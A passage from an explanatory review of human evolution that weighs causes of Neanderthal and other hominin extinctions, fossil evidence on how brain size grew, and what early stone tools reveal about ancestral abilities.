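where N is the population size, p₀ is the share in a population large enough for the problem to disappear, and A is the strength of the effect. Vaesen and colleagues set p₀ at one third, or one birth per woman every three years. In a population of 1,000, an A of 301 lowers the share to about a quarter, or one birth every four years, and all ten simulated populations died out. A four-year interval is unremarkable, since averages among recent hunter-gatherer groups run from 2.3 to 5.4 years.

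Nobody has measured A for Neanderthals or modern humans, so the model shows only that small numbers could have been enough to cause the extinction. It also doesn't explain the timing, because the Neanderthal breeding population had been small for more than 300,000 years by the estimates that Vaesen and colleagues cite. They suggest that incoming modern humans may have split the Neanderthals into more isolated groups, which would have made all these problems worse even without competition for food.

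The population estimates are uncertain. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* converts several of them into figures for Spain and Portugal, which range from 250 to 7,500 Neanderthals. In its simulations, a large population with a high birth rate would have survived unless it suddenly collapsed. Specialists nevertheless tend to see population size as the main cause. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, surveyed 216 of them and found broad support for demographic explanations, but deep division over the roles of competition and the environment.

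DNA published in 2026 has weakened the case for inbreeding as a cause of extinction. The older evidence came mainly from the Altai Mountains in Siberia, where close relatives had children together, and from El Sidrón in Spain, where *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* linked bone defects to inbreeding. But *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* found that the Altai groups were smaller and more isolated than later groups in Europe.

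Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied 27 Neanderthals from Belgium and France who lived within about 12,000 years of the Neanderthals' extinction. The best-preserved genome, from a Goyet individual about 45,000 years old, lacks the excess of long matching stretches on paired chromosomes found in the children of close relatives. Genetic diversity had not fallen, and three tests found no significant difference in the burden of harmful mutations between early and late Neanderthals. Two of the tests came fairly close to significance (P values of 0.08 and 0.096), so a small change is still possible. Benjamin Peter, a member of the team, said that this population "does not seem to be dying out" (Day, 2026, *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*).

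Another 2026 study, *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues), used mitochondrial DNA to estimate how the breeding population changed, and found a collapse just after the Goyet individual's time. The population began to fall steeply about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago. The estimate is rough because mitochondrial DNA passes down as a single unit. The two studies are compatible, since a population could have been healthy 45,000 years ago and nearly gone 3,000 years later. A collapse this fast leaves little time for harmful mutations to build up, so it looks more like the result of something new than the end of a long genetic decline.

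### Climate

Neanderthals had probably come close to extinction once before, when a severe glacial phase wiped out most of their older lineages. Fotiadou and colleagues found that almost all late Neanderthals in Europe belonged to one maternal lineage, which began to branch about 65,000 years ago. Archaeological sites from the preceding cold period cluster in southwestern France, so the survivors likely took refuge there and then spread back across the continent.

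That recovery is also the main problem with climate as a complete explanation. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates how much land had a climate that suited Neanderthals at different times. When they disappeared, about as much suitable land was available as 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they had survived all three of those low points. The study suggests that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* may explain why they died out this time.

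*Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* found that suitable territory stayed stable or grew while the Neanderthal population was shrinking. It proposes that scattered groups were stuck in southern areas where conditions were getting worse and could not reach better land in central Europe. If so, climate harmed Neanderthals by isolating groups from each other, which the simulations of small populations would predict to be dangerous.

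### Absorption through interbreeding

The Neanderthals may also have disappeared by merging into a much larger population of modern humans. Amadei and colleagues model them as many small groups of constant size. From time to time, a few modern humans join a group and have children there. The model assumes that the supply of newcomers never runs out and that neither population has any advantage. Each arrival lowers the Neanderthal share of the group's genes and nothing raises it, so after 10,000 to 30,000 years almost no Neanderthal genes are left.

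In a simplified model, small numbers of newcomers are enough to replace nearly all of a Neanderthal group's gene pool. If they replace 1 percent of it in each generation, the Neanderthal share after 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, which is less than 2 percent.

If absorption was the main cause, late Neanderthals should have carried more and more modern human DNA. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues count 16 Neanderthals from less than 50,000 years ago with usable nuclear DNA, and none has a recent modern human ancestor. By contrast, all 13 modern humans from Eurasia with genomes older than 40,000 years have Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. One possible explanation is that the children of mixed couples grew up mostly in modern human groups. A sample of 16 could also miss mixing elsewhere, especially in the Near East.

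A little mixing is enough to explain the Neanderthal DNA in living people. *Extremely Rare Interbreeding Events Can Explain Neanderthal DNA in Living Humans*, an earlier model that also gives neither side an advantage, found that exchanging one pair of individuals about every 77 generations would be enough. Absorption certainly happened, but the dilution model needs at least 10,000 years, and the two populations overlapped in Europe for less than that.

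In the best-supported account, Neanderthals were already few and scattered when modern humans arrived and made their situation worse. Researchers have not settled whether modern humans did this mainly by taking food or by breaking up the remaining groups.

### *Homo erectus* and the island species

Modern humans cannot have caused the whole gap. *Paranthropus* and the last australopiths died out hundreds of thousands of years before *Homo sapiens* evolved. The youngest known *Homo erectus* fossils, from Java, are about 110,000 years old, older than most evidence of modern humans in Southeast Asia. The last members of a species rarely leave fossils, so *H. erectus* and modern humans may have met, but nobody has shown that they did.

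The extinction of the two island species more closely resembles that of the Neanderthals. They disappeared around the time modern humans reached the region, and an island can support only a small population, so any newcomer would have been dangerous. But DNA survives poorly in tropical heat, so researchers cannot test for inbreeding, population collapse or mixing as they have with Neanderthals.

van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, looked for signs of competition across the whole hominin family. When species compete for a limited number of niches, new species should form more slowly as the number of existing species rises, and extinctions should speed up. The authors collected 385 dated fossil occurrences and estimated when each species arose and died out, allowing for the bones that never fossilized. They then tested whether those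 rates rose or fell with the number of hominin species alive at the time.

For hominins as a whole, new species seemed to form more slowly when many already existed, which fits competition for niches. Extinction was not clearly linked to the number of species, either across all hominins or in *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* alone. The study interprets this as a sign that climate mattered more for extinction than for the origin of species.

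In *Homo*, by contrast, new species probably formed faster when more hominin species existed, a pattern otherwise reported only in a few groups such as island beetles. *Homo* species also died out faster when there were fewer hominin species. The probability of this second pattern was above 99 percent in the versions of the analysis that corrected for missing fossils, and 77 percent without the correction.

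Simple crowding would produce the opposite pattern of extinctions. van Holstein and Foley suggest that a single innovative species may have replaced several others at around the same time, so that extinctions continued while the number of species was already falling. *Homo sapiens* might have done this recently, and *Homo erectus* might have done it to earlier forms of *Homo*. They acknowledge that climate, which their models did not test, may instead have caused several species to die out together. The study provides better evidence that competition affected how hominin species arose than how they died out, although the University of Cambridge announced that competition "played a major role in the rise and fall of hominins".

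The analysis also assumes that *Homo erectus* survived into about the last 10,000 years and *Homo floresiensis* until 20,000 to 40,000 years ago, but newer dating puts the youngest known remains of both much earlier. Moving those extinctions back would spread out the recent cluster and probably weaken the result for *Homo*.

Even with the better dates, the last few extinctions are too close together to look like a coincidence. Four known relatives of modern humans were alive about 65,000 years ago: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis*. All have since died out. Van Holstein and Foley give the average lifespan of a mammal species as about one million years. If the risk of extinction is constant, that average gives a species about a 6 percent chance of dying out in any 65,000-year period. If the four extinctions were independent, the chance of all of them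 happening in that time would be roughly 1 in 60,000. Small populations die out more easily, but even with an average lifespan of only 200,000 years, the chance would be about 1 in 170. Something probably linked these extinctions, and modern humans are the obvious candidate because they reached all four regions, although a shared change in climate could also have played a part.

### The "pulled up the ladder" hypothesis

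*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to whether human intelligence was a fluke. The hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983, holds that humans arose through a few events so improbable that they would never all happen on most planets with life. One argument for counting human intelligence among these events is that it seems to have appeared only once.

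Mills and colleagues reply that a trait can look unique for other reasons. It may have evolved several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out, or the first species to evolve it may have occupied the niche and kept others from evolving it. They suggest that human-like intelligence may have arisen more than once among hominins, or even among primates generally, and that humans then dominated the niche and drove the other lineages to extinction.

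The phrase comes from earlier work on the origin of life, where it had a slightly different meaning. It meant that a successful form of life changes the world so much that nothing like it can start again, although it can itself continue. For example, oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the chemical conditions in which life first arose. Applied to humans, the metaphor covers both the claim that modern humans removed existing rivals and the separate claim that their presence now prevents new ones from evolving. Only the first claim could explain the missing hominins.

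Mills and colleagues offer the hypothesis as a possibility and do not test it. Several findings would count against it:

- Relatives disappeared from a region before modern humans arrived. This is already true of the australopiths and may be true of *Homo erectus*.
- The two lived in the same places for a very long time without either declining. The rare-interbreeding model assumes that Neanderthals and modern humans shared the Middle East for at least 130,000 years, although they may have occupied it by turns.
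- Large animals that did not compete with humans declined at the same times and places, which would suggest climate instead.
- The extinct relatives lacked the abilities in question, in which case there was never a second human-like intelligence to remove.

If Neanderthals and modern humans shared an advanced ability, it may still have evolved only once, in their common ancestor. This matters for the hard-steps debate because Watson (2025), who defends the model in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, argues that a truly hard step should not occur twice on one planet. The ability's origin matters less for the apparent gap, which would be just as misleading if modern humans had removed a relative whose abilities were inherited from that ancestor.

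### How much an empty middle proves

Some people might take the absence of living intermediates as evidence that there were never many, and so that human abilities arose in a jump. To see how strong this evidence is, suppose a gradual history would have produced ten intermediate lineages and a jump only two, and that each lineage had a 10 percent chance of surviving to the present, independently of the others. The chance that none survive is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, after a gradual history and 0.9², or 0.81, after a jump. The absence of living intermediates is therefore about 2.3 times as likely after a jump as after a gradual history.

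That is weak evidence. It should raise the probability of a jump from 50 to 70 percent for someone who initially thought the two histories equally likely, and from 20 to about 37 percent for someone more doubtful.

The result depends heavily on how likely each lineage was to survive:

| Chance that each lineage survives | No survivors after a gradual history | No survivors after a jump | Ratio in favour of the jump |
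| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 0.03 | 0.49 | 17 |

The lack of living intermediates between apes and humans would be good evidence that few had existed if lineages usually survived, but not if they usually died out, since we should then expect a gap however many had existed.

The calculation also assumes that the lineages lived or died independently, which is implausible for the most recent ones. If one competitor was certain to remove every intermediate, the chance of finding none would be 1 in both cases. The ratio would then be 1, and the absence of intermediates would not be evidence of how many lineages there had been. If there was an even chance that such a competitor appeared, and the survival rate was otherwise the original 10 percent, the ratio would fall from 2.3 to about 1.3.

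*Homo sapiens* competed with its relatives but does not seem to have needed a large advantage to eliminate them, so their extinction need not be evidence that it had made a jump. *Living on the edge* found that lowering infant survival by less than 1.5 percent was enough to end the Neanderthals within 2,000 years. Small differences in growth also compound. If two populations start at the same size and one grows 0.1 percent a year faster, it will be about 1,100 times as large as the other after 7,000 years, roughly how long Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe.

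In *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark*, Peeters and Zwart (2020) argue that researchers studying Neanderthals have repeatedly looked for a "spark" that explains why modern humans survived, and have found a new one whenever evidence undermined the last. The simulations of small populations are a useful corrective because the populations that die out in them are identical to modern humans.

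If a difference of a percent or two in survival can decide which species takes over a continent, then a competitor that is only slightly better can drive its rival to extinction. On this reading, the Neanderthals' extinction is evidence that modern humans did not need a large jump in ability to replace them, and it does not show that such a jump occurred.

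## Brain size in the fossil record

Brains rot soon after death, but skulls sometimes survive, and the space inside a skull is only slightly larger than the brain that filled it. Brain volume is the closest thing to a mental trait that anyone can measure across millions of years of human evolution. Dated skulls can help show whether it increased steadily, in steps, or in a late jump, which comparisons of living species cannot show.

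The table gives average volumes from Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, with approximate dates for each group.

| Group | Years ago | Average (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chimpanzees | living | 405 | – | – |
| *Sahelanthropus* | 7 million | 360 to 370 | – | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3 million | 446 | 387 to 550 | 4 |
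| *Australopithecus africanus* | 3 to 2 million | 461 | 400 to 560 | 9 |
| *Paranthropus boisei* | 2.3 to 1.3 million | 508 | 475 to 545 | 6 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.3 to 1.5 million | 609 | 509 to 687 | 6 |
| Early *Homo erectus*, Georgia | 1.9 to 1.8 million | 640 | 546 to 775 | 5 |
| Early *Homo erectus*, Kenya | 1.7 to 1.5 million | 825 | 750 to 900 | 4 |
| Later *Homo erectus*, China and Java | 1.5 million to 110,000 | 959 | 780 to 1,225 | 15 |
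| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 300,000 | 1,227 | 1,165 to 1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 | 1,415 | 1,172 to 1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, ice age | 300,000 to 12,000 | 1,499 | 1,285 to 1,775 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | living | 1,330 | 1,250 to 1,730 | over 500 |
| *Homo naledi* | 335,000 to 236,000 | 512 | 465 to 560 | 2 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 to 50,000 | 426 | – | 1 |

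The species names are partly a matter of taste. Tattersall and colleagues would remove the Georgian skulls, *H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis* from the genus *Homo*. Their range of brain sizes for living people starts too high, since many healthy adults have brains smaller than 1,250 ml.

These figures rule out a late jump in brain volume, because *Homo heidelbergensis* had reached 92 percent of today's average more than 300,000 years ago. The ranges in the table also overlap, so every volume from 387 ml to 1,775 ml falls within at least one of them. *Evolving a Field* (2026) cautions that samples of this kind can mix fossils from several continents and hundreds of thousands of years, so they vary more than a population alive at one time would. Even so, fossils fill the whole gap between chimpanzees and living people on this one measure. It is harder to determine whether brains grew steadily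 or in steps.

### Measuring brains from skulls

Anthropologists estimate brain size from an endocast, a cast of the inside of the braincase. They used to make a physical cast, fill in any missing parts and measure how much water it displaced. Now they more often build the cast on a computer from CT scans. The two methods occasionally disagree. For the Ngawi skull from Java, water displacement gave 870 ml and a scan gave 959 ml. The cavity is also typically 5 to 10 percent larger than the brain, because it holds fluid and membranes as well (Dunbar 2026, *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*). Errors of this size are small compared with a threefold increase in brain size, but they are as large as the difference between Neanderthals and living people.

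Body size matters because larger animals generally have larger brains. A gorilla's brain is bigger than a chimpanzee's, but a gorilla is also far heavier. Australopiths probably weighed about as much as chimpanzees, so their brains were also slightly larger relative to body size. Later hominins often had bigger bodies. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) describes brain growth in *Homo* as closely tied to body weight at first and more independent of it over the last 500,000 years.

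Correcting for body size introduces its own errors. Most fossil skulls come without enough of the skeleton to estimate the animal's weight, so researchers have to use an estimate from other members of the species. They then usually predict brain size from weight using a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found a curve in data from 4,679 animal species. A straight line will therefore make some species' brains look larger or smaller for their body size than they are.

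### Growth across the whole family

In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) tested whether hominin brains grew gradually between 3.2 million and 500,000 years ago. They compared six models. In the three simplest, average brain volume stays around a fixed level, changes at random, or changes at random with a bias towards growth, which they call gradualism. The other three begin with a flat period and then switch to a new level, random change or gradualism.

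The team grouped the skulls into 200,000-year intervals and scored each model on how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for complexity. They measured proportional change, so growth from 400 to 800 ml counted for more than growth from 1,000 to 1,400 ml. Gradualism scored best by a wide margin. Removing ten crushed or incomplete skulls, including Yunxian, did not change this result.

A family's average brain size can rise without any species changing, if large-brained species appear or small-brained ones die out. In Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*, Du compares the possible causes of the increase to the ways a football coach can make a team heavier, which are sending the players to the gym, recruiting bigger ones or cutting the smallest. When Du and colleagues sorted the skulls into a few species, they found that 88 percent of the increase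 happened within lineages. The figure fell to 64 percent when they sorted the skulls into more species, because dividing one changing lineage into two species counts some of its growth as the replacement of one species by another. The rest of the increase came mainly from the appearance of *Homo* around two million years ago and the later disappearance of *Paranthropus* and other small-brained hominins.

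The researchers then asked whether constant natural selection could explain the growth within lineages. If selection acts at the same strength in every generation, brain volume multiplies over *t* generations by

(1 + eβ)ᵗ,

where β is the strength of selection and e is how readily the trait responds to it. They took 0.28 for β, a typical value from studies of living populations, and 0.00006 for e, from data on modern humans. Over 300,000 years, or about 11,110 generations, volume should grow by a factor of 1.2. At that pace brains would have grown more than fivefold over the 2.7 million years in the study, but they grew a little less than threefold.

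Brains grew too slowly for selection of ordinary strength to have been constant. Du and colleagues suggest that selection for larger brains came in episodes, separated by periods of random drift or no change that were too short to show up in the fossil record. If they are right, a trend that looks gradual in 200,000-year steps was uneven over shorter periods.

### Growth within species

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, asked more directly whether brains grew within species or when new species formed. They collected 285 skulls dating from about seven million years ago to the end of the last ice age. They split each skull's age into two parts, the average age for its species and the skull's difference from that average. If brains had grown only when new species formed, later species would have larger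 brains, but late members of a species would have brains no larger than those of early members.

The team instead found that later members of a species tended to have larger brains. After allowing for body weight and family relationships, they found no significant trend across species, and species with more splits in their ancestry did not have larger brains. Brain size also increased faster within later species. The increase was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *H. heidelbergensis* and *H. sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found that an accelerating trend fitted relative brain size best, though a model with acceleration and no overall direction did almost as well.

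To account for uncertainty, Püschel and colleagues ran the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, each with a different possible family tree and different plausible dates, body weights and species labels. They also tried 24 variants of the model, some of which merged species or dropped doubtful fossils, and the main result held.

The evidence for growth within species is stronger than the evidence against a trend between them, because there are far fewer species than skulls and the model attributes many of the differences between species to body weight and ancestry before estimating a trend. Another problem is that anthropologists may have put several species under one name, in which case the replacement of one by another would look like growth within a species. The random relabelling covered only species that researchers had already proposed for a given skull. Tattersall and colleagues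 think the record contains more species than anyone currently recognises, and they describe brain growth as "extremely episodic and irregular".

### The effect of time scale

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found that brain size increased roughly in steps. He merged 14 earlier datasets into one series of 233 skulls and grouped them into 100,000-year intervals, about the limit of precision for dating most of the fossils. Brain volume changed little from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, levelled off until about 700,000 years ago, and then rose again until near the end of the last ice age. These phases have no sharp boundaries, and some overlap by several hundred thousand years.

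Other researchers also find a turning point near the start of *Homo*. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* (2025) cites a model that dates it to 2.1 million years ago. Dunbar finds an upturn in brain size relative to body size about 2.5 million years ago, when *Homo* appears in his data.

Gingerich then repeated the analysis at different time scales, and the same skulls supported different conclusions.

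| Length of interval | Pattern in the same skulls |
| --- | --- |
| No grouping | Mostly little net change |
| 50,000 years | Flat periods alternating with random change |
| 100,000 years | Flat periods alternating with growth |
| 200,000 years | Random change alternating with growth |
| One line through the whole period | Steady growth |

Long intervals average away the variation between individual skulls that short intervals preserve. This largely reconciles Gingerich with Du and colleagues, who used longer intervals and included *Paranthropus*, which Gingerich left out. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, point out that a weak but persistent pressure towards larger brains would produce this mixture of noise at short time scales and a trend at long ones. They have a stake in this, since their own theory, that shrinking prey drove human evolution, depends on a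 sustained trend. But they also cite a survey of 251 fossil trait series in which directional change was the best explanation in only 5 percent of cases, or 13 percent with more sensitive methods, so a trend lasting two million years is unusual even if it was uneven.

In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (July 2026), Hubbe and Harvati found little sign of gradual selection. They measured the outside of 63 fossil *Homo* skulls and 24 recent ones, arranged them in two sequences, from early *Homo* to modern humans and from early *Homo* to Neanderthals, and compared six models of change. For the main changes in braincase shape, a random walk received more than 90 percent of the statistical support in both sequences. In the best models for braincase size, size varied around a constant average.

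That last result is hard to accept as it stands, because the braincases in the study did get larger from early *Homo* to *H. heidelbergensis*. The sequences have only five or six steps each, and the scoring method favours simple models when data are scarce. Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge that they may have had too few steps to test for bursts properly. When they dropped early *Homo* from the Neanderthal sequence, or merged all the Neanderthals into one group, models with a burst or a pull towards an ideal value fitted best. Their study gives good reason to doubt that constant selection drove brain growth, but it provides little evidence about whether the growth was smooth.

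### Bursts in inferred ability

In *The ten-million-year explosion*, Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023) concluded that general cognitive ability in primates evolved in bursts. They started with data on 68 living nonhuman species, for which earlier researchers had searched more than 4,000 publications for reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food. Species that do a lot of one tend to do a lot of the others, so the team adjusted the counts for how much each species had been studied and combined them into a single score. They worked out how this score rises with brain volume and then used volume alone to estimate scores for modern humans and 68 extinct primates.

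A score of zero is roughly the primate average, and each point is one standard deviation. Chimpanzees score 1.2, *H. habilis* 2.0, *H. erectus* 3.6, modern humans 5.1 and Neanderthals 5.3. The team fitted eight models of evolution to the scores. In the best one, change depends on how many times a lineage has split into new species and hardly at all on elapsed time. The largest rise came after the gorilla lineage split from the shared lineage of chimpanzees and humans, about ten million years ago.

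This conflicts less with the gradual findings than it seems. The study covers the whole history of primates, about 66 million years, so its "explosion" includes all of hominin evolution. Brain growth could have been steady for the last two million years and still look explosive beside 50 million years of little change. The score also rises by the same amount for each extra millilitre, whereas Du and colleagues measured proportional growth. An increase from 450 to 675 ml and one from 900 to 1,350 ml are both 50 percent, but the score rises by about one point in the first case and two in the second. Steady percentage growth therefore looks like acceleration on this scale.

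The link between volume and ability is also weak among the living apes. Gorillas have an average brain volume of 490 ml in this dataset and score 0.02 based on their observed behaviour. *Paranthropus robustus*, with 493 ml, has an estimated score of 1.47. The formula would therefore overrate gorillas by more than the difference between a chimpanzee and an average primate. Chimpanzees score 1.2 and bonobos 0.1, although they are very close relatives. If some of this difference comes from errors in the scores, those errors would make change appear to happen when species split, because the two have had so little time to diverge.

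The scores for extinct hominins are brain volumes expressed on a different scale, so they add no separate evidence of what those hominins could do. Studies that dated and compared the skulls directly are better evidence of how quickly hominin brain size increased over evolutionary time.

### *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*

The small brains of *H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis* do not fit a steady increase in brain size over time. The series that Du and colleagues studied ends before either species lived, and Gingerich left both out of his analysis because their brains were so unlike those on the line to modern humans. Püschel and colleagues included them and found that treating them separately did not change the result.

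Leaving them out makes sense in a study of how brain size increased among the ancestors of modern humans. But it also makes the record look more regular, because researchers choose which skulls to include partly by brain size. When *H. naledi* was alive, other hominins had brains two or three times as large, so no single curve can describe all hominins at that date.

The small brain of *H. floresiensis* has two possible explanations. If the species descended from *H. erectus* on Java, its brain shrank by more than half, partly because its body shrank too. If it descended from an earlier and smaller hominin, its lineage kept an ape-sized brain for perhaps two million years while brains in other lineages grew. In either case, hominins did not inevitably evolve larger brains, and the stone tools found with *H. floresiensis* suggest that it was more capable than its brain size would lead us to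 expect.

Even if one of these species had survived, the gap in brain size might be no narrower. If *H. floresiensis* alone had lived to the present, humans would have a much closer living relative than the chimpanzee, but that relative's brain would be about the size of a chimpanzee's.

### Missing skulls and hidden jumps

Gaps in the record can make gradual growth look sudden. Five of Gingerich's 33 intervals contain no skulls, and two of them, at about 2.8 and 2.7 million years ago, are close to the age of the earliest known *Homo*. If brains grew steadily during a gap, the skulls on either side would still differ sharply. A large-brained species can also seem to arrive suddenly because nobody has found its earlier members. Du and colleagues expect the first known appearances of species to move back in time and the last to move forward as excavators find more skulls.

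Errors in dating have the opposite effect. Suppose brains grew by a third within 20,000 years, and dates are uncertain by 100,000 years. Some large skulls would be dated to before the jump and some small ones to after it, so average brain size would seem to climb slowly.

Brain size could in principle have changed much faster than the fossil record can show. Gingerich estimates that brain volume typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, about 1,400 times the long-term rate. Most of these changes cancelled out. If they had all been increases, volume would have doubled in 46 generations, or less than 1,200 years. This is an extrapolation, and probably no population sustained that pace, but even a burst a hundred times slower would be hard to distinguish from gradual growth.

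The fossils limit how large a hidden jump in brain size could have been. Between the australopiths and modern humans, the largest increase from one group's average to the next is about a third, from *A. africanus* to *H. habilis*. At Gingerich's long-term rate of roughly 50 percent per million years, that increase would take about 700,000 years. If it had happened at once, it would count as a large discontinuity, but it is a small part of the difference in size between an ape's brain and a modern human's.

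Püschel and colleagues left out the Denisovans because no Denisovan brain volume was available. The Denisovan skull from Harbin now provides one, and it falls within the modern human range.

### Brain shape and wiring

A smooth rise in brain volume would not prove that ability rose smoothly. Changes in how brain regions connect might produce a new ability with no change in volume, and a larger brain might make little difference to behaviour. An endocast records the brain's overall shape and faint impressions of its outer folds, but not the connections between cells or how densely they are packed. Tattersall and colleagues add that researchers cannot closely measure the relative volumes of the different regions.

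Brain shape and size did not always change together. *Australopithecus sediba*, from about two million years ago, had a brain of 420 ml, smaller than the average for its earlier relative *A. africanus*, but the area behind its forehead seems to have had more humanlike proportions. Neanderthals and modern humans reached similar brain volumes with differently shaped skulls. Hubbe and Harvati describe Neanderthal brains as expanding within the long, low braincase of earlier *Homo*, while the modern human braincase became taller and rounder. Researchers cannot yet tell from shape alone what either kind of brain could do.

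Growth in brain volume does not show that evolution was favouring intelligence. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without direct selection for larger brains. In the model, brains grow because genes that affect brain size also affect the later development of egg-bearing follicles in the ovaries. This growth still requires difficult living conditions and, apparently, knowledge that builds up over generations. The model shows that a trend in brain size can be a by-product of selection on something else, but not that hominin brains actually grew this way.

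Average brain volume in *H. sapiens* has fallen by about 11 percent since the ice age, from 1,499 to 1,330 ml, according to Tattersall and colleagues. They call the decline dramatic, while Gingerich calls it slight. Even so, people invented farming, writing and mathematics during the same period.

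## What tools, fire and genes show about extinct humans' abilities

Archaeologists can measure brain size from a skull, but tools, hearths and butchered bones are better evidence of what extinct humans could do, because somebody had to know how to produce them. To judge how much know-how an object took, archaeologists try to copy it or watch beginners try. Finding a tool that is hard to make proves that its makers had the skill. The absence of such a tool is harder to interpret, because people may have lacked the skill or had no use for the tool, or it may have rotted.

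The table gives the earliest good evidence for several behaviours. Most of the dates come from Key's *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026), a review that focuses on Africa. The entries for making fire and for handles come from *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025).

| Behaviour | Years ago | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Striking sharp flakes | 3.3 million | Flakes and hammering tools at Lomekwi, Kenya |
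| Making handaxes | 1.76 million | Large stones flaked on both faces |
| Making bone tools regularly | 1.5 million | Shaped bones |
| Preparing a core for one planned flake | 900,000 | Victoria West cores, South Africa |
| Using fire | 780,000, perhaps 1.5 million | Heated sediment and stone |
| Making fire | over 400,000 | Pyrite and heated flint at Barnham, England |
| Building in wood, making spears | at least 400,000 | Preserved wood |
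| Fixing stone points to handles | widespread by 243,000 to 191,000 | Wear marks and traces of tar |

### Flakes and handaxes

To make a sharp flake, a toolmaker has to strike a stone core close to its edge, at the right angle and with enough force. Some wild chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, but *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* (Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and Archer, 2021) reports that chimpanzees without human training neither made nor used flakes. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige, 2022) describes an experiment in which modern human volunteers also struggled to make even simple flakes with nobody to learn from, and improved most when a teacher could gesture and talk.

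The first toolmakers had a skill that untrained chimpanzees lack, although their brains were probably not much bigger. Nobody knows which species they were. At Nyayanga in Kenya, excavators found *Paranthropus* teeth alongside stone flakes 2.9 million years old, so the skill may not have belonged to *Homo* alone. Archaeologists call this simple kind of flaking Oldowan, and Key counts up to 15 hominin species that lived at some point while it lasted.

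Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, searched the dates of African Oldowan sites for gaps long enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make stone tools and later reinvented them. They found none. This is consistent with a single unbroken tradition, but the record could look the same if several groups had invented flaking separately at overlapping times.

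Handaxes took more control to make than simple flakes. One hard blow will break off a flake, but the finer work on a handaxe requires the maker to prepare the edge first so that the stone breaks in the right place, according to the archaeologist Dietrich Stout (quoted in Emory University, 2021). Hominins made handaxes for well over a million years, which some anthropologists see as a sign that toolmakers were copying without improving.

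Paige cautions that some of the sameness among handaxe industries comes from the name archaeologists give them, "Acheulean", which covers tools that differ a great deal. Paige adds that toolmakers with short childhoods may have had too little time to learn anything harder. According to Key, preparing the edge of a core, which toolmakers began to do about 500,000 years ago, takes more force than any earlier way of handling one. An improvement that seems to reflect a mental change may therefore have depended on changes in the wrist and fingers.

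A handaxe doesn't always prove that its maker intended to make one. In an experiment that Paige describes, Mark Moore and Yinika Perston struck flakes from stone cores, choosing at random among the suitable places to strike, with no plan for the final shape. Some of the cores ended up as handaxes. Later handaxes are harder to explain this way. Paige cites an estimate that a modern person would need more than a hundred hours of practice, plus spoken instruction, to match the thin handaxes that hominins made at Boxgrove in England about 500,000 years ago.

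### Counting the steps in a stone tool

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity…*, Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to date when toolmaking became too complicated for anyone to work out alone. Cumulative culture is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it. Many animals learn from one another, but what they learn isn't cumulative if each of them could have discovered it alone.

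Paige and Perreault needed a measure that worked equally well on a three-million-year-old cobble and a Hawaiian adze. They used the procedural unit, meaning one distinct step in making a tool, an idea from *Measuring the complexity of lithic technology* (2013). Paige's dissertation, which used an earlier and smaller dataset, lists 33 of these steps, including striking with a hard hammer, turning the core, grinding an edge and heating the stone so that it flakes better. A step counts once, however often the toolmaker repeated it. For their 2024 paper, Paige and Perreault compared 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*.

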